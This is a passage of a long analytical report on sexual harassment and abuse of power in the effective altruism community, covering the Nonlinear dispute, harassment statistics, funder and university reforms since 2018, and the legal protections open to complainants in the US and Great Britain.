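Several of TIME's sources thought the popularity of polyamory, in which people have more than one partner with everyone's consent, made men who controlled opportunities more willing to recruit younger women into such relationships. Nobody had good data on how common polyamory was, but one former EA data scientist guessed 30 percent.

Others saw prejudice in this. In an anonymous comment on the British board's statement, one woman wrote that the "polyphobic" comments, together with what she saw as cruelty towards Cotton-Barratt, made her feel less safe than the harassment did. Another woman replied that she would now never report anything to the Community Health team, saying that disproportionate reactions discourage openness.

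Polyamory could raise the number of unwanted advances, since people with partners may still be looking for more, and a woman cannot assume that a married man is not interested in her. But single people also make advances, and many polyamorous people are not looking for anyone new. The pressure Gopalakrishnan described, however, is harmful because the men treated her refusal as a failure of reasoning.

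Cotton-Barratt wrote that he had been "newly open to polyamory" when he made his mistakes, although in practice his marriage had been monogamous. The boards did not mention polyamory in their findings, which concern power, repetition and women who could not easily get away. A monogamous or single man could have done everything the findings describe. A rule against mentors and funders propositioning the people who depend on them would cover this conduct without judging anyone's private relationships.

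### Is the rate unusual?

Young (2026), in *EA sexual harassment*, argues that nobody has shown EA to be worse than other communities. The Community Health team handled about 19 cases of interpersonal harm in 2021, which fits Wise's estimate to TIME of roughly 20 complaints a year. Young judges that three to six of the 2021 cases clearly involved sexual misconduct, a yearly rate of 0.03 to 0.13 percent in a community of 4,700 to 10,000 people. At Harvard, Stanford and MIT, the yearly rates are about 0.6 to 2 percent for reports and 0.09 to 0.17 percent for formal investigations.

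Young is right that a count of seven or eight women does not give a rate. But one serious weakness of his own comparison is that it divides the number of complainants by everyone in each community, although most people who report are women and EA has relatively few women. If all the complainants were women, and women make up 30 percent of EA and half of a university, his figures become about 0.1 to 0.4 percent of women in EA and 0.2 to 0.3 percent of women at the universities, so EA no longer looks better.

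The other weakness is that the number of complaints depends on how willing people are to complain. Only one of the four situations involving Cotton-Barratt reached Wise as a complaint from the woman concerned. Young acknowledges the general problem and cites Durham University, which rose to near the top of British rankings for reported sexual assault after it made reporting easier.

The share of men complicates the question further. Suppose that each year, 1 percent of the men in any community each harass a different woman. In a group of 500 men and 500 women, five women are harassed, or 1 percent of the women. In a group of 700 men and 300 women, seven women are harassed, or 2.3 percent. Each woman in the second group faces more than twice the risk, although the men behave no worse. EA could therefore be unusually risky for women even if its men behave like men elsewhere.

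A woman who had organised community events for more than three years doubted that the comparison mattered much. She told Young that it would be important if 40 percent of her attendees were harassed, compared with 10 percent elsewhere. If the figures were 8 and 10 percent, she would rather spend the time making her events safer. Young answered that knowing the rate helps in choosing a remedy, since copying universities makes sense only if they do better. Both points are sound, but neither affects the judgement on the Cotton-Barratt case, where the failure was in handling known reports.

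A year earlier, in *On sexism in the effective altruism community* (2025), she had argued that EA was neither particularly sexist nor particularly free of sexism. By the time she replied to Young, she was no longer sure what she thought.

### Surveys of members

Young quotes a comment comparing women who read Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists, by whether they identified with EA. Eighteen percent of those who did said they had been sexually harassed at work at some point in their lives, compared with 20 percent of those who did not. The figures for harassment outside work were 57 and 61 percent. Young gives no sample sizes, and differences this small may be due to chance. The questions covered the women's whole lives, including the years before they had heard of EA, and the comparison group read the same blog. The commenter did not think anything could be concluded either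 way.

*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024), from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys EA's members, tracked members' satisfaction over time and asked about reasons for dissatisfaction. The results can show whether members are losing confidence, but they do not measure harassment. TIME's article also appeared less than three months after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was EA's best-known donor. A fall in satisfaction between 2022 and 2024 could have come from either scandal or from something else.

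CEA came closest to studying the question directly. In December 2022 its Community Health team began a project on the experiences of women and gender minorities. Catherine Low wrote that she was open to finding that things were very bad or, on the whole, not that bad. The team planned to draw on the members' survey, conference feedback forms and the reports it received. According to Young, it later did about 40 interviews. Young could find no published results by May 2026.

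Forty interviews can show what kinds of things happen and where, but are too few to give a useful rate. Even if the team had picked the women at random and a quarter of them had been harassed, the true share could be from about 14 to 40 percent. CEA's conferences had more than 6,000 attendees in 2022, and a question on the conference form about specific unwanted behaviour would give a yearly figure, though only for those events.

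## The Nonlinear dispute, 2023

Nonlinear, a small AI safety charity, had two workers who lived and travelled with its founders. In September 2023, seven months after TIME's article, Ben Pace, who worked on LessWrong, published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023), which reported the workers' accounts of isolation, low pay and fear of retaliation. The founders threatened to sue him for libel before he published, and in December they published a novel-length reply. The dispute is mainly about alleged abuse of power, not sexual harassment. No court or tribunal examined the workers' claims, so they remain allegations, although the founders accept many of the facts behind them.

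### Living with the boss

Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded Nonlinear in 2021. It ran small projects for EA and AI safety, such as a podcast of forum posts read aloud by software, and helped people start new organisations. Spartz, who had made his money from websites, paid for most of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Nonlinear $599,000 in the first half of 2022.

Woods and Spartz, a couple, moved with a third colleague between rented houses around the world once or twice a month. Two workers, whom Pace calls Alice and Chloe, lived with them. Alice joined them as a friend in November 2021 and started work around February 2022. She was developing a project for which Nonlinear had raised money. Chloe, a recent graduate, ran operations and was also the founders' personal assistant. Both had left by the summer of 2022. Nonlinear paid each of them $1,000 a month in cash and covered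 rent, food and travel.

The founders were therefore their employers, housemates and mentors, and most of their social contact. Ozy Brennan, a blogger who checked Nonlinear's reply and its appendices against Pace's post, describes how these roles conflicted. As a mentor, Woods advised Alice on whom to spend time with, and as a housemate she could see whether Alice followed the advice. When Alice worried about money, Woods told her as a friend that the problem was anxiety, but Woods also had a say in Alice's pay.

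In a comment under *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, Chloe described depending on the founders for transport. She wrote that the group often lived in isolated mountain towns and that she could not drive. When she needed to visit a city half an hour away three times for a medical errand, she expected the founders to say that driving her was not worth their time, so she looked for reasons that would appeal to them, such as a shop there that sold Spartz's favourite cereal.

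As at Leverage, if Alice and Chloe fell out with the founders, they could have lost their income, housing and companions at once, usually in a country where they knew nobody else. The founders also introduced them to leading figures in AI safety, so a quarrel might have affected their next job too.

Woods describes the same arrangement as a job that many people would love. Chloe beat 75 other applicants for it. She had two paid hours a day to study whatever she liked, and lived in warm places among visiting researchers. Others might have enjoyed it, but they would have been just as dependent on the founders.

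### How Pace investigated

Pace managed a shared office for people in these communities, run by Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong. When Woods asked to visit in early 2023, one person he consulted said that former workers felt exploited and feared retaliation. He let her come and told her about the concern. On the first day of the visit, someone else in the office gave him a similar warning. Woods then told him that Alice was dangerous and untruthful. Woods also said she expected that she and her staff would not say bad things about each other.

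Pace had planned to post one paragraph in the office chat. The person who had warned him objected that posting it could lead to reprisals against the two women, and the plan grew into an investigation. According to his *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* (2023), it took about 320 hours over six months. He interviewed 10 to 15 people who had dealt with the founders, read messages and bank records, and obtained written consent from both women. He also said he would pay each of them $5,000 of his own money after publication, for their courage and the dozens of hours they had given him.

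He was 85 percent confident that Alice and Chloe had been more dependent on their bosses than staff at any other organisation he knew of in the field, and equally confident that they had good reason to fear retaliation. He was 90 percent confident that they had left hurt and worse off financially, with almost no professional benefit. He also warned readers that he had searched for negative information and had not tried to give a balanced picture.

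Part of the fear came from Spartz's stories about past business conflicts. Several people told Pace that Spartz boasted of intimidating opponents, and one said he had talked of hiring someone to stalk an enemy. Spartz denied this, saying he must have been describing what other people might do. He said he told harsh stories to toughen naive young people.

### What Nonlinear's documents settled

Woods wrote most of *Nonlinear's Evidence* (2023), which appeared on December 12 with contracts, messages, bank records and about 200 pages of appendices. The main points for which she offered evidence came out as follows:

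| Allegation | Nonlinear's evidence | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Chloe had only a verbal agreement on pay | A written contract and recorded interviews | Contradicted, though what counted as pay remained unclear to her |
| Nonlinear did not pay Alice | Bank records and messages | Pace had dropped this before publishing; Alice confirmed receiving about $8,000 |
| Nobody would fetch vegan food for Alice when she was ill | Messages about getting her food | Contradicted; Alice still disputes some details |
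| The workers could not live apart from the founders | Alice's weeks living elsewhere | Contradicted as worded; Woods does not dispute refusing to pay for separate homes |
| Chloe risked jail by driving without a licence | The usual penalty, a fine of about $50 | Jail claim wrong; both sides agree that she drove for one to two months |
| The founders discouraged contact with family and partners | A guest policy; Chloe's boyfriend stayed for two of her five months | Largely contradicted, but Brennan found pressure to favour "high value" people |
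| Woods asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border | Messages about medicine from a pharmacy | Both sides agree on a request; they dispute what it covered and whether it was legal |
| Woods threatened Alice's career | Her explanation of the messages | Both sides accept the messages and dispute their meaning |

Nonlinear answered the specific claims well, starting with the strongest. Within days of Pace's post, it published *When might we see a more detailed response from Nonlinear?* (2023), which included screenshots about the food. Pace had seen some of them before he published his post.

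The drugs claim is less clear. Woods said in December that the request was for antibiotics and ADHD medicine. But according to Pace's summary of his September call with the founders, they told him that the request also covered recreational drugs, and that they dropped it when they learned a prescription was necessary. Spartz replied "Good summary!" to that text. Pace quoted those words but left out what Woods says came next, that some points still needed clarifying.

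Woods wrote that Nonlinear always paid on time, but Brennan found in Nonlinear's own screenshots that Alice received her April pay in mid-June and her May pay in July. Nonlinear had sent the April payment on time, and a check by the bank seems to have delayed it.

Woods valued Chloe's package at about $70,000 a year. Brennan calculated that a quarter of what Nonlinear spent on Chloe went on things she needed for work, such as flights and a laptop. On a $70,000 package that is $17,500, more than the $12,000 a year she received in cash. A professional nanny who had also managed households commented that people in her trade do not accept travel as pay, and charge extra for being away from home. Chloe had agreed to the terms and could not fairly say that Nonlinear had cheated her, but she could not save the part of her package that went on travel or use it to rent a room of her own.

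Woods also stressed that only two of Nonlinear's 21 workers had complained. Brennan could confirm 12 to 14 workers, including interns, and Pace thought Woods was counting volunteers and short-term contractors. Only two people both worked for the founders and lived with them, and that number matters more than the total.

In the reply, Woods put quotation marks around her paraphrases of what Pace and the workers had said, often making their claims cruder and easier to refute. She once attributed to Chloe a sentence that Pace had written about his own impressions. She also published private information about the workers to explain their complaints, which Brennan called "completely beyond the pale" as a response to criticism.

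### The messages about Alice's career

The dispute over retaliation centers on messages that Woods sent Alice after Alice left. In Woods's own paraphrase, she told Alice to stop attacking her, or Woods would have to defend herself by telling the truth, which would end Alice's career. Woods argues that a private warning is kinder than going public, and that people call it bravery when a junior person tells her side and retaliation when a senior person does.

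Woods had some reason to feel wronged, since people who had talked to Alice came away believing that Nonlinear had paid Alice $500 or nothing. But Alice was looking for work in a small field where Woods had many contacts. The founders also told Pace that they had offered Alice rooms with friends if she promised not to tell those friends lies about them. Asking someone who needs housing to promise this is close to abuse of power even if she has been lying, because the people who control the rooms decide what counts as a lie.

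### Three days to answer

*Effective Aspersions* (TracingWoodgrains, 2023) made the most thorough case against Pace's method. TracingWoodgrains, a law student who also worked for a podcast, had no ties to either side. According to the critique and a comment on it by Jeff Kaufman, who had long urged critics to show organisations their drafts, Pace sent the founders an outline of his claims about three days before publication. He then spoke to them for three hours, about 1 percent of the time he spent on the investigation. They saw a draft, which contained further allegations, 21 hours before publication.

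The founders asked for a week to gather evidence. Pace and his colleague Oliver Habryka refused, partly because they had promised the workers a publication date. Defenders of the decision argued that sources are most at risk after the accused has seen a post but before the public has, because they cannot yet show a worried employer what is going on. That risk is real, but the founders already had the list of claims, so another week would only have prolonged a risk that already existed. Pace had also told them that he expected "you'll be able to show a bunch of the things you said", so he should have waited to see the evidence.

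TracingWoodgrains and Habryka presented an anonymised version of the dispute to three journalists, two of them TracingWoodgrains's bosses. Katie Herzog would have delayed publication. Jesse Singal would have pressed the accused for specifics quickly, without letting them stall indefinitely. Helen Lewis of The Atlantic warned against promising sources a publication date. Kaufman suggested asking the accused for proof, by a deadline agreed in advance, on the few points where they thought the author was most clearly wrong, which would have exposed the weakest claims within days.

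### The libel threat

When Pace would not delay publication, the founders threatened by email to sue him and Lightcone for the maximum damages if he published the draft as it stood. Woods says they only wanted more time, but some readers of the email thought they were also demanding changes to the text. Many in the community saw the threat as proof that the workers' fear had been justified.

Defending a libel suit is expensive even for people who win, and neither worker could easily have afforded it. If such threats became normal, few people without money would report an employer. But the founders had evidence against several claims and no other way to make Pace look at it. TracingWoodgrains pointed out that under American law, someone who repeats a defamatory claim is generally as liable as the person who first made it, even if they name their source. Kaufman would be sad to see libel suits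 become common, but he concluded that this threat was not wrong. Nonlinear did not sue. Woods wrote that a lawsuit would have increased the chance of an AI catastrophe, presumably by distracting people who work to prevent one.

### Paying the sources

Woods argued that Pace had committed $10,000 before seeing her evidence, and that this made it harder for him to admit a mistake. TracingWoodgrains noted that most mainstream American newspapers ban payments to sources because they can create conflicts of interest. Habryka saw Lightcone's willingness to pay as a point in its favour.

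Pace's payments cannot explain the workers' basic story, since they had been telling it to people in EA for about a year before he published. The payments could have made them less willing to withdraw details, because Pace would pay only after publication. Helping with an investigation takes time, and people who have just left a badly paid job may not be able to help for free. It would be better for someone other than the investigator to pay them for their hours, whether or not anything is published.

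### Nobody else to ask

Pace had never done investigative journalism before, and he held power himself because he helped run the community's main website. Woods included anonymous complaints about him in her reply to show how easily one-sided research can damage anyone, then told readers not to think worse of him for them. But the workers had few better places to take their complaints, which were about Nonlinear's own managers. It was unclear whether employment law covered the workers, and a volunteer panel like CFAR's could not have made the founders cooperate.

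The workers had complained to CEA but asked it not to tell Nonlinear. CEA then stopped inviting Nonlinear to present at its conferences. This protected the workers but punished the founders for accusations they could not answer. Pace himself criticised this kind of secret punishment. Four people agreed to talk to him only if he kept their information from CEA's Community Health team. He called the team an "institutionalized whisper network" and thought closing it might do more good than leaving people with a false sense of safety.

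Chana, a manager on the team, replied under *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* that the team was not the EA police, did not see pursuing justice as its mission, and often had no permission to ask for the other side of a story. She thought the team's benefits outweighed any false sense of security, and said it acted on what it heard far more often than Pace believed.

One commenter proposed private arbitration between Lightcone and Nonlinear, which had roughly equal resources. Arbitration would suit two organisations better than it would a worker like Alice, who said she had €700 in the bank when she quit. The funders could have helped earlier by requiring Nonlinear to pay proper salaries and name an outside person to take complaints.

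### Afterwards

Readers revised their views in both directions. In the comments on Woods's reply, one said that Pace had been careless with facts but still found Chloe's account credible and worrying. Another thought the most inflammatory claims were probably false but would have stopped funding Nonlinear because of how Woods responded.

Pace said he would check the claims that most contradicted his post and publish the results. He had already made three small corrections in September, one of which removed the third team member from a sentence about intimidation. Becker, one of his interviewees, had written that both workers wanted to protect that person. The list of edits under the post shows no changes prompted by the December reply.

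He did no more investigations of this kind, though he offered to continue if someone paid Lightcone about $800,000 a year. Nobody could require the next investigator to follow Kaufman's advice on deadlines and on checking claims with the accused.

Nonlinear continued its existing projects for a time. Its podcast, the Nonlinear Library, ran until September 2024 and closed because the forums had started their own audio channels. Spartz still described himself as a co-founder on his EA Forum profile in June 2026. In her reply, Woods called the accusations almost entirely false or misleading, or normal events made to sound terrible. She also said that Nonlinear's staff now worked remotely, that the founders no longer lived with employees, and that they would not use the same pay arrangement again.

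## What universities and research funders changed after 2018

Funders of academic science began attaching conditions about harassment to their grants in 2018, five years before the Nonlinear dispute. Universities have since changed how they supervise and fund some students, restricted relationships between staff and students, and tried new ways of taking reports. Funders and auditors have counted notifications, sanctions and missing paperwork, but hardly anyone has measured whether harassment has decreased.

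### Wellcome and the National Science Foundation

Wellcome, a British charity and one of the world's largest funders of medical research, was the first to act. From June 2018, it required institutions to report formal investigations into bullying or harassment by people on its grants, and their outcomes. Wellcome could then send a letter of reprimand, remove the person from the grant, withdraw the funding or refuse new applications for a time.

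It used these powers within weeks. In August 2018 it withdrew £3.5 million from a cancer geneticist in London and barred her from applying for two years, after 45 current and former colleagues alleged bullying. This was a decision about funding and does not settle each of the allegations.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds much of American science outside medicine, followed in October. A university must notify NSF within ten business days if it finds that a principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a grant, committed harassment, or if it puts the investigator on leave or takes other administrative action over harassment. The duty applies even if the conduct took place outside the funded project (NSF 2021). NSF can then replace the investigator or reduce the grant, and it can suspend or end the grant if those steps are not enough.

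NSF received 16 notifications in the first year, more than its officials had expected (Mervis, 2019, *NSF Receives Reports of 16 Cases of Alleged Harassment by Grantees*). That is still few for an agency that makes thousands of awards a year, and it does not show how common harassment is, because universities have to notify NSF only after they have acted.

### What happened when someone checked

The accounting firm Sikich examined 100 grantees, chosen at random within four bands of funding, for the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF Award Recipient Compliance with NSF's Harassment Terms and Conditions* (2025). It found that 47 had broken at least one of NSF's conditions on harassment or could not show that they had followed them all. Some of these conditions date from after 2018 and cover conferences, travel and research away from campus.

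| What NSF required | Grantees tested | Fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Report harassment decisions properly | 8 | 5 |
| Include the reporting duty in agreements with partner institutions | 69 | 14 |
| Have a conduct plan for off-site research and give it to participants | 10 | 6 |
| Have a conduct policy for conferences and make it available | 42 | 35 |
| Check that meetings visited on travel grants have a policy | 11 | 8 |

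Two of the eight grantees that had reported harassment decisions did so only because of the review, and three others missed the deadline. All five were in the highest funding band, so a lack of administrative staff probably doesn't explain these failures. The eight would not include a university that hid a decision from both NSF and the reviewers, so actual compliance could be worse.

The conference result is less certain because Sikich counted missing documents as a failure, and an organiser may have had a code of conduct but kept no proof of circulating it. Still, 23 of the 42 grantees could not produce a conference policy. A plan that nobody hands out probably helps no more than the unenforced rules that Nelson and colleagues found at some field sites.

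In mid-2026, NSF still listed the notification duty as part of every research award. But NSF is replacing the rulebook that contains many of its grant conditions, and R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds* reports that the June draft dropped references to universities' duty to have coordinators for Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in education. The law remains in force. After receiving more than 3,000 comments, NSF published a revised draft in October and accepted comments on it until November 27, according to FASEB's *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026).

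A new NSF rulebook would not automatically end the notification requirement, which also appears in NSF's separate grant conditions. The conference requirement is more likely to end because it comes from the old rulebook.

### The National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had never removed a principal investigator from a grant for sexual harassment before 2018. By June 2021 it had received more than 300 complaints, most of them about sexual harassment, and 75 investigators had lost their place on a grant, according to The Scientist's *Sexual Harassment Complaints in Academia Are Up Since 2018*.

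In 2019, NIH opened a web form that anyone could use to report harassment. From June 2020, an institution that asked to change the leader of a grant had to disclose whether the reason was a concern about harassment or safety. Since July 2022, a law passed that year has required institutions to tell NIH within 30 days when they remove or discipline senior people on its grants over harassment, bullying, retaliation or hostile working conditions. This requirement covers more kinds of abuse of power than NSF's rule. NASA has had its own reporting condition since April 2020, according to a table from Michigan State University.

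*The National Institutes of Health Generally Implemented the Safe Workplace Federal Reporting* (2025), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services, counts 830 cases between January 2018 and May 2024. Individuals reported 699 (84 percent) and institutions reported 131, so a funder that relied only on its grantees' reports would miss many cases. Reports from institutions rose from 24 in 2021 to 42 in 2023, and NIH officials think the new duty to report was one reason.

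The auditors studied 37 cases closely, but did not choose them at random, so the proportions may not hold for all 830. NIH acted in all 24 cases in which institutions had substantiated the allegations, for example by removing the scientist from peer review or from a grant. In 15 of these, it also took steps affecting the grant itself, such as ending it or allowing its transfer. It demanded reports on the working climate in four.

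Institutions upheld 8 of the 20 complaints from individuals in this group, did not uphold 11, and had not yet decided one. The 11 complaints not upheld were not necessarily false. In some cases the person who had written to NIH did not want to discuss the matter with the institution, and one allegation was about an incident several years old.

NIH has no legal power to investigate harassment at a university, so it depends on what the university chooses to tell it. In one case, an institution was not fully open about a scientist's record, and NIH let several grants follow the scientist to a new employer before it learned the extent of the allegations. In two other cases, scientists complained to NIH, but their institutions rejected the complaints and found that the scientists themselves had broken the rules. NIH accepted those conclusions, and it says it does not interview investigators before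 acting. The institutions may have been right, but a university could punish a complainant in the same way, and NIH would struggle to notice.

NIH also did nothing when institutions missed the deadline. In four of the 15 cases where the 2022 reporting duty applied, they reported between 32 and 50 days after acting. After the audit, NIH promised to send warning letters.

### Scientists who leave before the inquiry ends

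If a scientist resigns while under investigation, the old employer has little reason to finish the inquiry or tell the new employer about it. American academics call this "passing the harasser". In 2021 NIH told Congress that it could not look into sexual misconduct allegations against an oncologist because he had left his NIH-funded employer a year before anyone complained to NIH, according to The Cancer Letter's *House committee asks NIH about "pervasive culture of sexual harassment" in research*.

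Congress addressed this problem in a law signed in February 2026. NIH's *Recent Updates* (2026), published in August, requires institutions to complete an investigation even if the accused leaves, as a condition of keeping their NIH funding. NIH will normally refuse to transfer the person's grant until the institution has resolved the concerns, and NIH may share findings with other institutions it funds.

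This law is the most promising of the funder rules because the person loses the chance to start again elsewhere with the same grant. But it covers only senior people named on NIH awards, so a postdoctoral researcher who harasses a student could still leave unnoticed. It might not have applied to the oncologist either, since it mainly concerns people who leave during an investigation.

### Complainants who want confidentiality

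Requiring universities to notify funders may deter some people from reporting harassment. A doctoral student paid from her supervisor's grant has to consider that her complaint could end it. Critics raised this problem when NSF drafted its rule. NSF can partly address it by replacing the investigator and keeping the award going, and it asks universities to leave complainants' names out of notifications. In a lab with three students, however, colleagues can probably guess who complained.

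Many American universities require staff to report anything they hear about a sexual assault, whether or not the student agrees. In *Compelled Disclosure of College Sexual Assault* (2018), Kathryn Holland, Lilia Cortina and Jennifer Freyd examined 150 universities' policies and found that nearly nine in ten covered all or most employees. They found little evidence that such rules benefit victims. A student who confides in a lecturer may set off an inquiry she didn't want, and may tell nobody next time.

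But without a duty to report, staff can protect a colleague by doing nothing, and several people may each know only part of a pattern. That happened at CFAR and with Cotton-Barratt. The University of Oregon tried a compromise in 2017, under which most teaching staff who hear of an assault must offer help and follow the student's wishes, while certain senior staff must report it.

Funders' rules interfere less with a complainant's choice of whether to complain than these campus rules do, because NSF and NIH require institutions to notify them only after the institution has acted. By then she has usually made her complaint, although she may not have expected it to reach a funder.

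### Supervisors, committees and bridge funding

To help prevent harm, the National Academies also recommended in 2018 making students less dependent on one person, through networks of mentors, supervision by committee, and funding from a department instead of a single investigator's grant.

Parts of this existed already. British doctoral students normally have at least two supervisors. NSF's graduate fellowships pay students for three years, so they can change supervisors without losing their stipends, and some NIH training grants support students through a programme. Researchers could test the effect of independent funding by asking fellowship holders and students on a supervisor's grant, in the same departments, the same questions about harassment. The National Academies' report did not include such a comparison. Congress has since told NSF to arrange a follow-up study with the Academies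 on how harassment affects people in the scientific workforce, according to NCURA Magazine's *NSF Award Terms and Conditions to Prevent Harassment* (2023).

Spreading supervision across several people may do more to make reporting harassment less risky for students than to reduce the number of incidents. Medical students train under many supervisors and rarely depend on one scientist's grant, yet in the University of Texas survey, women in medicine reported harassment about twice as often as women in science. Medicine differs from science in many other ways, so this does not show that shared supervision fails. But a student with more supervisors also meets more people who might harass her.

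A second supervisor helps the student very little if he is a junior colleague of the first and needs his support for promotion. The arrangement works best if the second supervisor comes from another group and sometimes meets the student alone.

Bridge funding pays people while they move away from a supervisor. In 2021, MIT introduced a scheme that guarantees doctoral students about a semester of support while they look for a new supervisor. Students can use it without making a formal complaint, which suits those who only want to leave. But the university may never learn why students keep leaving the same professor unless someone counts the departures.

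NIH took a similar step around the same time. A timeline from the Health Research Alliance (2024) lists sexual harassment as a qualifying event for NIH's re-entry supplements, which add money to an existing grant so that a researcher can join it. The researcher must first find a scientist with an NIH grant who will take her on, which is hard if her only reference would come from the person she is leaving. The HHS auditors did not look at the supplements, so their report does not cover how often researchers use them or what happens to those researchers afterwards.

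### Rules on staff and student relationships

Some universities have banned staff-student relationships that they once treated as private. In 2019, Princeton barred faculty from sexual or romantic relationships with any student, including graduate students. In 2020, University College London banned relationships between staff and students they are responsible for, and Oxford did the same in 2023. University College London also requires staff to declare other relationships with students, so that someone else can take over decisions about those students.

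Supporters of a ban on staff-student relationships argue that a student cannot easily refuse someone who marks her work, and that other students suffer if he favours her. A ban also removes the need to decide, after the relationship ends, whether she consented freely. Opponents answer that students are adults, and that couples who fear dismissal will hide relationships they might otherwise have declared. The case for a ban is strongest where one person supervises or assesses the other, and weak for, say, a librarian and a doctoral student in a different department who met outside the university.

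In England the regulator now requires universities to act. The Office for Students' condition on harassment and sexual misconduct has applied in full since August 1, 2025. Universities must:

- publish their policies and support arrangements in one easily found place;
- train students and staff;
- investigate fairly and have enough staff to do it;
- stop using confidentiality agreements to keep students from talking about what happened to them;
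- take steps that could make a real difference in preventing abuse of power in relationships between students and the staff responsible for them.

A university can meet the last requirement with a ban, but it may choose other steps. The regulator can fine universities that break its conditions, which gives the rule more force than a voluntary code. However, complainants get nothing directly from a fine.

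The regulator surveyed final-year students in 2025, before the condition came fully into force, so the results can serve as a baseline. More formal reports in a later survey could be a good sign, because people tend to report more when reporting is easier. A fall in the share of students who experienced specific unwanted behaviour would be better evidence of success.

### Training and grievance procedures

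In *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019), the sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev tested the most common workplace programmes. They followed 805 American firms over 32 years and recorded when each introduced harassment training or a formal grievance procedure. Firms seldom have usable figures on harassment, so Dobbin and Kalev looked at the number of women in management. Women often leave a job after being harassed there, so a programme that works should help a firm keep its female managers.

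They found that:

- grievance procedures were followed by falls in the number of women managers;
- training for all employees, which mostly lists forbidden behaviour, was followed by falls too;
- training for managers, which teaches them to notice trouble and step in, was followed by increases.

In a later article for the *Harvard Business Review*, Dobbin and Kalev estimated that white women's representation in management fell by about 5 percent over five years after employee training and rose by about 6 percent after manager training. The results varied between groups of women and with how many female managers a firm had.

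Their explanation is that employee training treats the men who attend as likely offenders, and some react by taking complaints less seriously. Manager training instead gives participants a job to do. They also argue that grievance procedures often provoke retaliation without satisfying the person who complained.

The number of women managers is an indirect measure that can change for many reasons. A firm may adopt a grievance procedure because it already has a serious problem, in which case women might have left anyway. Dobbin and Kalev compared each firm with itself over time and controlled for many other changes, which helps but cannot rule this out. Their data also end in 2002, long before most online training.

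Having no procedure can also cause problems. Alice and Chloe had none at Nonlinear, and their dispute ended up on a public forum. Dobbin and Kalev themselves recommend adding options, such as an ombuds office, where a confidential adviser outside the chain of command can explain someone's choices without starting a case. They also favour bystander training, which teaches people what to do when they see harassment.

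### Holding a report until there are two

Many people will complain only if they know they are not alone. In *Information Escrows* (2012), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed letting them file a report that a third party keeps sealed until someone else accuses the same person. Callisto, the nonprofit that surveyed Y Combinator's founders, brought a version of this idea to American campuses in 2015.

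Suppose Dana leaves a laboratory in March and files a record in Callisto that identifies her former supervisor by his phone number or a social media account. Nobody contacts him or the university. In October Farah, who has never met Dana, enters the same details. Callisto detects the match, and in the current version a lawyer contacts each woman separately to explain her options. They can complain together, go to a journalist or the police, or do nothing. Farah's account is far more persuasive because she did not know about Dana's.

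How well this works depends on how many people the same man has harassed and how many more of them would file a sealed complaint than an ordinary one. In the following illustration, each woman has a 20 percent chance of making an ordinary complaint and a 40 percent chance of filing a sealed one, independently of the others.

| Women he has harassed | At least one ordinary complaint | At least two ordinary complaints | A match between sealed reports |
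|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% | 16% |
| 4 | 59% | 18% | 52% |
| 8 | 83% | 50% | 89% |

With four women, matching nearly triples the chance that two accounts will be linked. With one or two, it is less likely than the ordinary system to bring anything to light, provided the women who file sealed reports make no other complaint. If sealed reports attracted no extra people, the 40 percent would fall to 20, the last column would equal the one before it, and the only gain from matching would be privacy.

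Callisto has said that student victims who visited its site were several times as likely to report to their college as other victims. But people who look for a reporting tool are probably more likely to report anyway, so the figure does not show that the tool caused the difference.

Matching also takes time. In the example, the supervisor could have harassed someone else in the seven months after Dana's report, and Dana might have complained openly if filing a sealed report had not felt like enough. Two friends could coordinate false accounts. Someone who suspects he has been reported could file a record against himself to see whether it matches, which is one reason to verify users and have a person handle each match. In a small community, two women may have heard the same rumour or compared their experiences before filing, which would make their reports weaker evidence than two independent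 ones.

After a match, someone still has to investigate. Dana and Farah can take their accounts to the university that employs the supervisor. If he were an independent researcher who ran workshops in a shared house, they would know about each other but might have nowhere to take their accounts.

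## Whom the law protects

The options open to someone in Farah's position depend partly on her legal relationship with the man she has reported. Suppose a man who helps decide a large AI safety funder's grants takes a woman to dinner to talk about her work. He asks her back to his hotel room, and asks again after she says no. She might work for the funder as an employee, contractor or unpaid fellow, live on one of its grants, or study at a university where he also teaches. Or she might only share a house with him, or have met him at a party. Depending on the relationship, her rights for the same conduct range from a claim against a large organisation to no claim at all.

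### When an advance becomes harassment in law

In Great Britain the main statute is the *Equality Act 2010*. It defines sexual harassment as unwanted conduct of a sexual nature that has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity, or of creating an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment for them. A tribunal judging the effect considers how the woman perceived the conduct, the circumstances, and whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect. One incident can be enough. It is also harassment to treat her worse because she said no, for example by dropping her from a shortlist. (An investigator later applied this test to a complaint at CEA.)

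American federal law sets a higher standard. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans sex discrimination at work, and courts treat harassment as discrimination only if it is severe or pervasive enough to change someone's working conditions. Two requests over dinner would probably not meet that standard, unless the employer then punished her for refusing. California has had a lower standard since 2019, when its legislature declared that a single incident can be enough to take a workplace harassment claim to trial.

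In January 2026 the EEOC, which enforces Title VII, voted 2–1 to withdraw its 2024 guidance on harassment. The withdrawal removed an official explanation of complainants' rights but did not change those rights. The EEOC's chair said that the statutes and Supreme Court precedent remained in place (EEOC, 2026).

The table gives the position in December 2026. It leaves out criminal law, which applies to sexual assault in every row.

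| Her relationship | Who owes her a duty under US federal law | In California | In Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Employer with 15 or more employees | Employer of any size, and the man himself | Employer of any size, and usually the man himself |
| Contractor | Nobody | The organisation that hired her, and the man himself | The organisation, if she must do the work personally |
| Student | University that takes federal money | The same, and the teacher himself | University |
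| Unpaid fellow | Usually nobody | Host organisation | Probably the host, if it provides training or work experience |
| Grantee | Nobody | The man himself, and perhaps the funder | Perhaps a funder that takes public applications |
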